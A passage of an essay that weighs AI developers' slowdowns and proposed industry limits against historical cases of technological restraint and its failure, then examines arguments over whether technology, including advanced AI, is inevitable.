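Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Several prominent safety researchers draw the opposite conclusion from its record, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that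 it was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

Others think the pauses are simply good business. After OpenAI's August slowdown, Semafor argued that "Safety is the product", because a company whose agents attack strangers will not last long. The Deep View called the slowdown commendable and good publicity. If these explanations are right, the pauses are examples of the market limiting unreliable products, and they don't show that developers are very willing to give anything up. The pauses should then end as soon as the embarrassing fault is fixed, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in October.

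Self-interest explains Anthropic's 14-day rule less well, because customers never see how its researchers use an unreleased model. It may better explain the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI want for all developers. Anthropic leads, and its proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would make it harder for rivals to overtake it. OpenAI has been struggling to keep up, and its proposed limit on how capable models may become would hold the leader back first. Both companies might still be sincere and their proposals sensible, but other developers will notice that each proposal would benefit the company that made it.

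Even developers that trusted each other could not simply agree to slow down. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Anthropic also holds that a pause would have to cover the whole industry and other countries, or one developer would overtake the rest. Amodei insists that authoritarian states, the rivals he trusts least, must not build powerful AI first. In the race model, this corresponds to a very high *e*, which leaves even a leading developer that wants to be careful little room to slow down.

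## Past technologies that were held back

Despite rivalry, scientists, companies and governments have sometimes given up technologies they could have built and seem to have had good reason to want. Two groups of researchers have collected such cases, partly to find out whether anyone could hold back AI.

### Two lists of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, listed about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which still needed analysis. He defined restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use, but his survey is much broader than that definition. He rated each case subjectively for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to AI, and he described many of the cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

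Some of these technologies were clearly held back by choice. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Others were just delayed. People had been weaving for about 5,000 years before the flying shuttle, which speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, because nobody had thought of it earlier.

The research group AI Impacts set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where an actor might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. A company that drops a product for fear of being sued would not qualify. The group has investigated nuclear power, vaccine challenge trials and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate). Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists candidates that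 the group has not investigated, including airships, fracking and recreational drugs.

The two lists classify Excalibur, an American plan for a space-based missile defence, differently. Maas attributes its end to worries about risk and treaty commitments. AI Impacts puts it with the collapses in AI funding, in a separate group of cases where somebody failed to pursue an apparent advantage for some other reason.

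### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The potential gain was obvious early on. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that a Stanford student, Peter Lobban, proposed in 1969 that altered bacteria could make human hormones.

Another Stanford student, Janet Mertz, was the first to hold back. She planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, insisted that she stop because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and she gave up the experiment. In 1973 her fellow student John Morrow, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, copied frog DNA in bacteria instead, which seemed less dangerous. Mertz's caution changed who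 did the first such experiment with animal genes and delayed it by perhaps two years.

Then the whole field held back. In July 1974 Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or that linked animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone complied.

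The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most work continue under precautions that matched its estimated risk. The safest experiments required wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench, while the most dangerous ones allowed required airlocks, showers and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins.

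The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. Researchers who wanted federal grants had to follow them, but privately funded companies did not. Some local politicians wanted tighter limits. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, stopped all recombinant DNA research for three months and later extended the ban by four months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* recounts. A citizens' board then recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines.

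The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. In 1980 many researchers who used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which appeared in about 80% of studies, no longer had to send the NIH details of their experiments, and in 1981 the agency's advisory committee voted to exempt research with that strain (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The strict period had lasted less than five years.

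The delay probably did little harm, because researchers found ways around the rules. One team racing to copy the insulin gene moved to a high-security laboratory in Britain. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach. Boyer's new company, Genentech, built an insulin gene from chemicals, which avoided most of the restrictions because the guidelines mainly covered natural DNA from animals and viruses. Genentech won the race in 1978.

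Participants and historians disagree about why the restraint ended. Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, which suggests that they relaxed the rules because the danger was small. Yi puts more weight on money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Safety evidence and commercial interest both supported relaxing the rules, so the case doesn't show whether the rules would have survived if the work had proved both dangerous and profitable.

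### Human reproductive cloning

Cloning a person would mean putting the nucleus of an adult's cell into an egg and growing the result into a baby. It could give someone without eggs or sperm a genetic child, or produce a genetic copy of a child who had died. It became a practical possibility in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* quotes a prediction from that period by Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had led protests against recombinant DNA in 1977. He predicted that by 2025 people might live in a world "utterly different" from anything before.

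Governments reacted within weeks. In March 1997, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off as well. Britain made cloning a person a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, after years of disagreement over whether to forbid cloning embryos for research too. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, although the Food and Drug Administration says anyone who wants to try needs its permission.

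The refusal to clone humans has lasted nearly 30 years. Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raëlian religious movement, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never offered proof, and nobody has confirmed a case since. At least one group was therefore willing to ignore everyone else's disapproval, but it probably could not clone a baby.

This restraint has required little sacrifice. Few people want a cloned child, and the method still fails most of the time. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys with a similar method reported in 2018 that they had transferred 79 embryos to surrogate mothers and got two surviving babies. A clinic with that record would have to put women through dozens of failed transfers and miscarriages for each living child. Pet owners pay about $50,000 for a cloned dog, so there is some demand for copying a loved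 one, but the owner of a dog-cloning clinic doesn't risk prison over failed embryos.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power offers steady electricity with very little air pollution or carbon dioxide. In a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what the United States gave up by making new plants so expensive. It supposes that better regulation would have made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and about as cheap as natural gas. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion. The benefits depend heavily on which fuel the reactors replace:

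| Yearly benefit | Replacing coal | Replacing natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | $16 billion | Close to zero |
| Less climate damage | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Fewer premature deaths | 20,000 | 2,000 |

By this account, protesters and regulators together held back nuclear power. Local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964 and then built national organisations. They never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger was unsure whether activists had intended this or whether the commission had no reason to want more plants.

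Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power through open political decisions. In Germany, opposition to a plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement that helped to create the Green Party. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every reactor, and the last shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of the German plants cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011. The French government, by contrast, chose a huge building programme in the 1970s without a parliamentary debate, and France now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

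The American estimate depends on how cheap nuclear power could have become. One industry analysis puts electricity from a new American plant at around $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction is about $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. At that price, construction would be $30 and the total would be $60, which is cheaper than most coal plants but only equal to gas. It is uncertain whether Americans could ever have built at Korean prices.

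Recent nuclear projects have gone far over budget. Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026) reports that two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost nearly $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and started about seven years late. Hinkley Point C, still under construction in England, has nearly doubled in cost after more than 7,000 design changes. Regulation contributed to these overruns, but so did inexperience, because neither country had started and finished building a reactor in decades.

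Demand from AI data centres has now weakened the restraint on nuclear power. Jacobs recalls in *Big Tech's AI boom is reviving America's nuclear power debate* that when American electricity use was flat, utilities closed plants such as Palisades in Michigan and cited cheap gas. In August 2025 regulators cleared Palisades to operate again. Microsoft had already agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident. The reactor's owner had closed it in 2019 because it lost money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

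The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) counts technology firms among the nuclear revival's main backers, and warns that public opposition could return if local communities bear the risks and gain little. In a critical report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf wrote that AI companies wanted between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028. Building a large reactor takes about a decade, so most of that can't come from new ones. Writing in Utility Dive, the energy analyst Amory Lovins objected that technology firms rarely sign contracts for particular nuclear plants. So far the revival consists mostly of plans, purchase agreements and reopened reactors. But it suggests that decades of American restraint depended partly on a lack of buyers willing to pay extra for the electricity.

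### Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, thousands of people receive a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, researchers infect the volunteers on purpose, so the trial needs far fewer people and takes about two months. Heninger's other case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months.

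The estimate starts from the pandemic's total losses in the United States, which were $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million lives over 25 months. Two months' share of that is $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares deaths in the years before and after vaccination began, gives only about 20,000 lives. Worldwide, the study suggests trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or even millions of lives.

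These figures are probably far too high. Researchers first have to produce the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that makes volunteers only mildly ill. The study says this usually takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as little as eight, but assumes it could have been finished by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. Even if it took only eight months, the work would have had to start in November 2019, before doctors had identified the disease. If researchers had started in mid-January 2020, after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, they would have had results in mid-November, about when Pfizer published its results from an ordinary trial (18 November). The study also estimates that skipping this preparation and infecting volunteers straight from patients might have saved six months, but calls that estimate very speculative.

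Heninger mainly blames institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve medical research on people. Congress required them in 1974 after a series of scandals, including one in which researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. Researchers can't appeal a board's decision. A board attracts blame if it approves a study that goes badly, but gets little credit for one that saves lives. More than 38,000 people volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials, yet the first one began only after several vaccines were in use.

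The case study names no board that refused to approve a challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, so companies may never have asked. They had an alternative, because the disease was so common that ordinary trials produced results in four months. Boards had also allowed challenge trials for malaria, influenza, cholera and other diseases. Ethical doubts seem to have made challenge trials slow and rare without prohibiting them. *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically*, a later analysis, found the risks of COVID-19 challenge trials clearly acceptable for eligible volunteers.

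Competition between countries did not end this restraint. Cautious countries can move slowly without falling behind if their less cautious rivals are also less skilled. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but that the vaccines were less effective. It attributes their lower effectiveness to the best medical research still being in the West.

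### How a few people can stop a technology

Hardly anyone in these four cases had to persuade a whole society. Berg's letter worked because a few hundred biologists knew one another and had reputations to protect. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young, because politicians and the public look to them to decide what is acceptable. Scientists can also use this influence to end a taboo. In 2006 a famous chemist published a paper in favour of studying geoengineering, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

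Norms are stronger when somebody can enforce them. Korzekwa suspects that if Pfizer had defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers, it would have lost its standing with doctors and might not have survived. He acknowledges that norms sometimes fail, as when the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret.

Withholding money is quicker, since a government can do it without passing a ban. Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning within weeks. But a funding cut affects only people who need the money, which is why critics of the NIH guidelines worried from the start about private companies. It also gives the funder two conflicting jobs. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff argued that the agency paying for most of the research should not also police it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research,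 1975-1981*.

Expensive licensing can do more lasting damage to a technology than the people who write the rules intend. Building usually gets cheaper with practice, and the cost often falls by a constant fraction each time total output doubles. If every doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it roughly in half. An industry that stops building doesn't get those savings, so its product stays expensive, which gives customers another reason not to buy it. Korzekwa thinks this happened to nuclear power after about 1970. When it does happen, opponents can later say truthfully that the technology is uneconomic.

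Public fear started or strengthened most of these restrictions, but nobody controlled what policies it produced. Italians responded to Chernobyl by rejecting nuclear power altogether, when they could have demanded better reactors. The size of the harm doesn't predict the reaction very well. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, while air pollution from coal kills far more people each year and hasn't shut down the coal industry.

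A small body with a veto can then keep the restriction in place after the fear has faded. A review board or safety regulator does not share in the profits from a new drug or power plant. Korzekwa finds it impressive that such bodies can block things worth many billions of dollars, and attributes this partly to the fact that people blame them for bad approvals but not for lost opportunities. A veto holder that stands to gain, as the NIH did because it wanted its own research to succeed, is more likely to relax the rules.

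### Were these technologies worth having?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that people mostly give up technologies that don't work or aren't profitable. If so, the lists contain ordinary business decisions that look like restraint in hindsight.

An argument in the comments on Maas's essay shows how hard this is to settle. Maas had written that electric cars were as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the early 1900s but declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader called this "deeply implausible" and said batteries had only recently become good enough to compete. Another replied that economic and cultural causes can't be neatly separated. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand crank, this reader said, and investors might have put more money into batteries if buyers had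 cared more about pollution. The first reader answered that the energy density of batteries had grown about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and asked for a comparable measurement of the effect of masculinity.

The reader who blamed batteries has the better case. By 1912 an electric roadster cost more than twice as much as a typical petrol car, and electric starters were about to make the hand crank unnecessary. The reply is still partly right, because an early lead can last. The economist Matt Clancy describes how some inventions get ahead largely by accident and then attract most of the later improvements. But even if Maas were right about masculinity, buyers would have been choosing a product they preferred, not resisting a temptation, so the example supports the market claim more than the restraint claim.

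The strength of the objection varies across the four main cases. It fails for recombinant DNA, which worked and made people rich as soon as the rules allowed it. It largely succeeds for human cloning, which still doesn't work well enough for a careful doctor to attempt. Nuclear power falls in between. Germany made a real sacrifice when its government closed reactors that were already built and running cheaply. In the United States, a new plant could hardly have competed with cheap natural gas in the 2010s, even under much better regulation.

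Challenge trials worked too, but it is unclear who would have profited from them. Heninger thought that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier. His colleague Korzekwa was less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Governments had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says the temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Most of the benefits of cleaner air or a shorter pandemic go to people who pay the inventor nothing, so a company that ignores those benefits is following normal market incentives.

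### What the lists leave out

Maas argues that his survey probably undercounts restraint, because the weapons that states abandoned are less well remembered than the ones they built, and some left no record. He adds that people often explain restraint afterwards by assuming that the technology was never viable. Historians could explain Germany's nuclear phase-out this way in 50 years if they see only that nuclear power had become expensive.

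Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. Both projects searched for cases of restraint, and neither took a random sample of tempting technologies to see how many were held back. AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then chose promising ones to study. Even if all of Maas's 160 cases were real, they would be 80% of the total if there had been 200 tempting technologies, and 8% if there had been 2,000. Nobody knows the total, so the lists can't be used to estimate how likely restraint is, though they can show that it is possible and how it works.

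The results also depend on what counts as one case. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. That is a strong record of restraint if each country counts as a case, but a failure if the technology does, because several other countries built the bomb. Recombinant DNA, nuclear power and challenge trials also went ahead somewhere or returned within a few years. Of the four main cases, only human cloning has no confirmed exception, and it offered the least to anyone who broke the rules.

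## Restraint that failed, and the claim that technology is inevitable

Biological weapons, embryo editing and artificial cooling of the climate seemed to offer more than human cloning did, and in each case someone went ahead despite a treaty, a professional norm or public opposition.

### Biological weapons after the 1972 treaty

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The country gave up little by doing so, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, committed its members never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it did not provide for routine inspections.

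The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded its leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. In the mid-1970s, while American biologists were pausing their recombinant DNA experiments, the Soviet government was building Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked like a civilian drug industry. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

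In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. Western governments began to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

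Secrecy was easy because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Many Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet Union was therefore partly racing against a programme that no longer existed, and the treaty gave neither side a way to check.

### Edited embryos

CRISPR is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. A child born from an embryo edited with it can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it.

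Less than three years later, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so editing exposed the girls to risk for very little medical benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some had objected privately, but none had made it public.

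Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The norm against such experiments then recovered. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and there was no confirmed birth of another edited child in the next seven years.

Wealthy investors have since put the norm under strain again. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive disclosed that it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Its backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Both say they will establish safety before anyone attempts a pregnancy. By the end of 2025 they had raised money and recruited scientists, which is much less than He Jiankui did, but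 they were working openly towards what he had done in secret.

They still face a legal barrier in the United States, where Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications to start such pregnancies. A company could go to a more permissive country, but it would face the same technical problems there. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University found that cutting an embryo's DNA often made it lose part or all of a chromosome. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can also have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need editing.

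### Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. The particles that formed reflected sunlight and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Aircraft could deliberately release sulphur dioxide to produce the same effect. For decades most climate scientists avoided even studying the idea, partly because they feared it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. That taboo on research faded after 2006, but reluctance to experiment outdoors lasted longer.

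Harvard researchers spent years planning a balloon experiment that would have released at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust. In 2021 they called off a test flight over Sweden that would have released nothing, after Indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

In Mexico in 2022, the founder of a start-up called Make Sunsets launched two balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide without asking anyone. Mexico then announced a ban. The company moved its launches to the United States and sold "cooling credits" to customers. Its balloons are far too small to affect the climate, but the launches showed that a scientific norm does little to restrain people who don't need scientists' approval.

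Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is making a more serious attempt. It raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles and the equipment to spread them, and says it would deploy them only for governments. The British government's research agency ARIA is paying for small outdoor experiments, so public money has begun to weaken the restraint as well.

American states have moved the other way. Tennessee banned the practice in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some of the support for these laws came from people who believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals, a worry unrelated to the scientists' reasons for caution. A state ban also can't keep out particles released elsewhere, because they spread around the world.

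In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a modest cooling programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. That is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average month in the third quarter of 2026. Many governments could therefore afford to cool the planet, but so far none has tried. A programme of that size would need thousands of flights a year, and nobody could hide it.

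### The case for inevitability

Some people conclude from failures like these that restraint can only delay a technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. By their account, civilisation will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses.

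The three worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Tamay Besiroglu a traitor when he announced the company. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

People who claim that technology is inevitable draw much of their evidence from simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier statement of the thesis, adds that at least three other people had built working telephones years before.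 If Bell had never been born, people would still have had telephones at about the same time.

Isolated civilisations also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, their ancestors and those of the Aztecs had been separated for more than 10,000 years. The Aztecs nevertheless had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that societies keep finding the same solutions because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

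They discount nuclear power as a counterexample because coal and gas do the same job. In their view, the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible.

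Their other examples of failed control are less relevant to building frontier AI. Catholic monarchs failed to control printing, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the United States gave up on restricting strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case, the technology already existed and people could smuggle or copy the design. This is a good reason to doubt that governments could recall an open-weight model, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could stop someone from building the next large data centre.

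They argue that full automation follows because a tool is only as productive as the person who uses it. Somebody with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They expect the same logic to apply to virtually every job, and they think any country that refuses the machines will fall far behind.

### How competition could force a technology on everyone

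This argument would be stronger with an explanation of why societies adopt technologies that many of their members dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one in 2015, called military–economic adaptationism. He explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

A group can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else gains much from using it. Once another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must adopt it too or gradually lose its resources to the other. Historians of technology used to say that a technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". People anticipate this pressure, so they may adopt a technology long before anyone attacks them or drives them out of business.

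Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century and kept most foreigners out for over 200 years. Gunsmiths continued to make old-fashioned matchlocks, so Dafoe goes too far when he says the country forgot how to make guns. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

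Japan's choice lasted until foreigners had both the means and the wish to overturn it. The sea protected the country for more than two centuries, and a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less time. AI companies, whose leads last only months, have no comparable protection.

The three broken restraints fit Dafoe's mechanism poorly. The United States lost nothing by giving up biological weapons, even while its main rival built the largest programme in history. Edited embryos could not help a country compete until the children had grown up. A cooler climate would benefit other countries as much as the one that paid for it. The people who broke these restraints acted out of fear, ambition or conviction, and nobody had to copy them to survive.

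A determined actor can break a rule, but restraint collapses generally only if the violator gains such a large advantage that everyone else has to follow. Advanced AI could plausibly give that advantage, because it could do research, write software and plan military operations. The claim that technology is inevitable is therefore much more convincing for AI than for most of the technologies that people have tried to hold back.

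### Inventions that nobody made

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, accuses Mechanize of treating technology like divine predestination, which conveniently leaves the people who speed it up blameless. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but argues that people choose which of the available options to build.

Drago's neatest example is the wheel, because Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that separate civilisations developed. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians point out that they had no animals suited to pulling carts, but Drago replies that they could still have built wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas and loaded goods onto the animals' backs. People can therefore have an apparently useful idea for centuries without applying it.

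He also argues that the thesis is unfalsifiable. If a society never develops a technology, a determinist can say that it offered no decisive advantage or that it will be developed later. Inventions that nobody ever made are even harder to use as evidence against the thesis, because they leave no trace. If the Romans had not invented their unusually durable concrete, nobody would know it was missing.

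We can look for some of these gaps by measuring how often two people make the same discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* compares several such measurements. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later count of protein structures found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of them. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents. Famous lists of simultaneous inventions therefore make independent discovery look more common than it is for ordinary ideas.

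More people look for important ideas than for minor ones. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main discoveries would probably be made even without any one discoverer, but the details might not be. The discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes obvious only afterwards.

Wars and closed borders provide a larger test. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides lost touch, and the subjects of their papers grew further apart each year. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Clever, well-funded people can miss something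 for decades, even though others have shown that it is possible.

### Dates, safeguards and the final result

Suppose that somebody has a probability *q* of making a particular invention in any given year. The probability that nobody has made it after *n* years is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 2–3%, the chance that nobody makes the invention within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If *q* is 10%, the chance is only 12%. The thesis is right in the sense that the invention becomes practically certain if people wait long enough, as long as *q* stays above zero. But a ban that cut *q* from 10% to 2% would increase the median wait from about 7 years to 34, which is most of a working lifetime.

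Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible. This concession matters more than their tone suggests, because if delay is possible, their thesis can't be used to predict whether full automation will arrive in 2030 or 2080. Their best evidence about dates is that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe makes a similar point about neural networks, whose basic methods couldn't be worked out until compute was cheap. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was bound to find what worked.

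Drago replies that the AI boom itself came from unusual choices. Google published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. His estimate is a guess, and probably too high if Dafoe is right, but a difference of several years is easy to believe.

Whether safeguards will be ready in time is even less certain than when a technology will arrive. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car. Economic pressure probably made some kind of car inevitable, but it did not ensure that the seat belt would come in time. Drago likewise sees no reason why cyberattack tools must come before defensive ones. Trying to develop protective technology first is called differential technological development.

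Drago's main evidence that deliberately developing a substitute can work is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before they could compete, and they are now often the cheapest sources of new electricity. Renewables supply about a third of the world's electricity, not "close to half" as Drago claims. More importantly, solar and wind power came after more than a century of burning coal. They are good evidence that people can speed up the development of a substitute, but not that people can have one ready before the harm begins.

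Dafoe thinks the approach is important but doubts it is easy. Somebody has to find two routes that would both work, predict where each will lead and persuade people with money to take the better one. He also thinks that claims about missed alternatives, such as early electric cars, are often exaggerated. In the essay *Are Technologies Inevitable*, Clancy is more optimistic about policy and concludes that major kinds of technology would probably appear eventually if history ran again, but that people can greatly change their timing, order and details.

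Drago's proposals for AI are less convincing than his history. He expects a large market for tools that help people compete with the machines replacing them, at least while workers still have money to spend. But employers usually decide whether to automate a job, and better tools help an employee only if the employee and the tools together cost less than the machine. He also notes that very few people can advance frontier AI, so their refusal would matter. That point has weakened since he made it, because AI now does a growing share of the research.

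Individual decisions can also affect whether there is any technological future. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *Human agency at stake*, a contribution to the same debate, describes another critic's view that a few people and events have an outsized effect on history. A technology can't be inevitable if a war or accident could destroy the society that would have built it.

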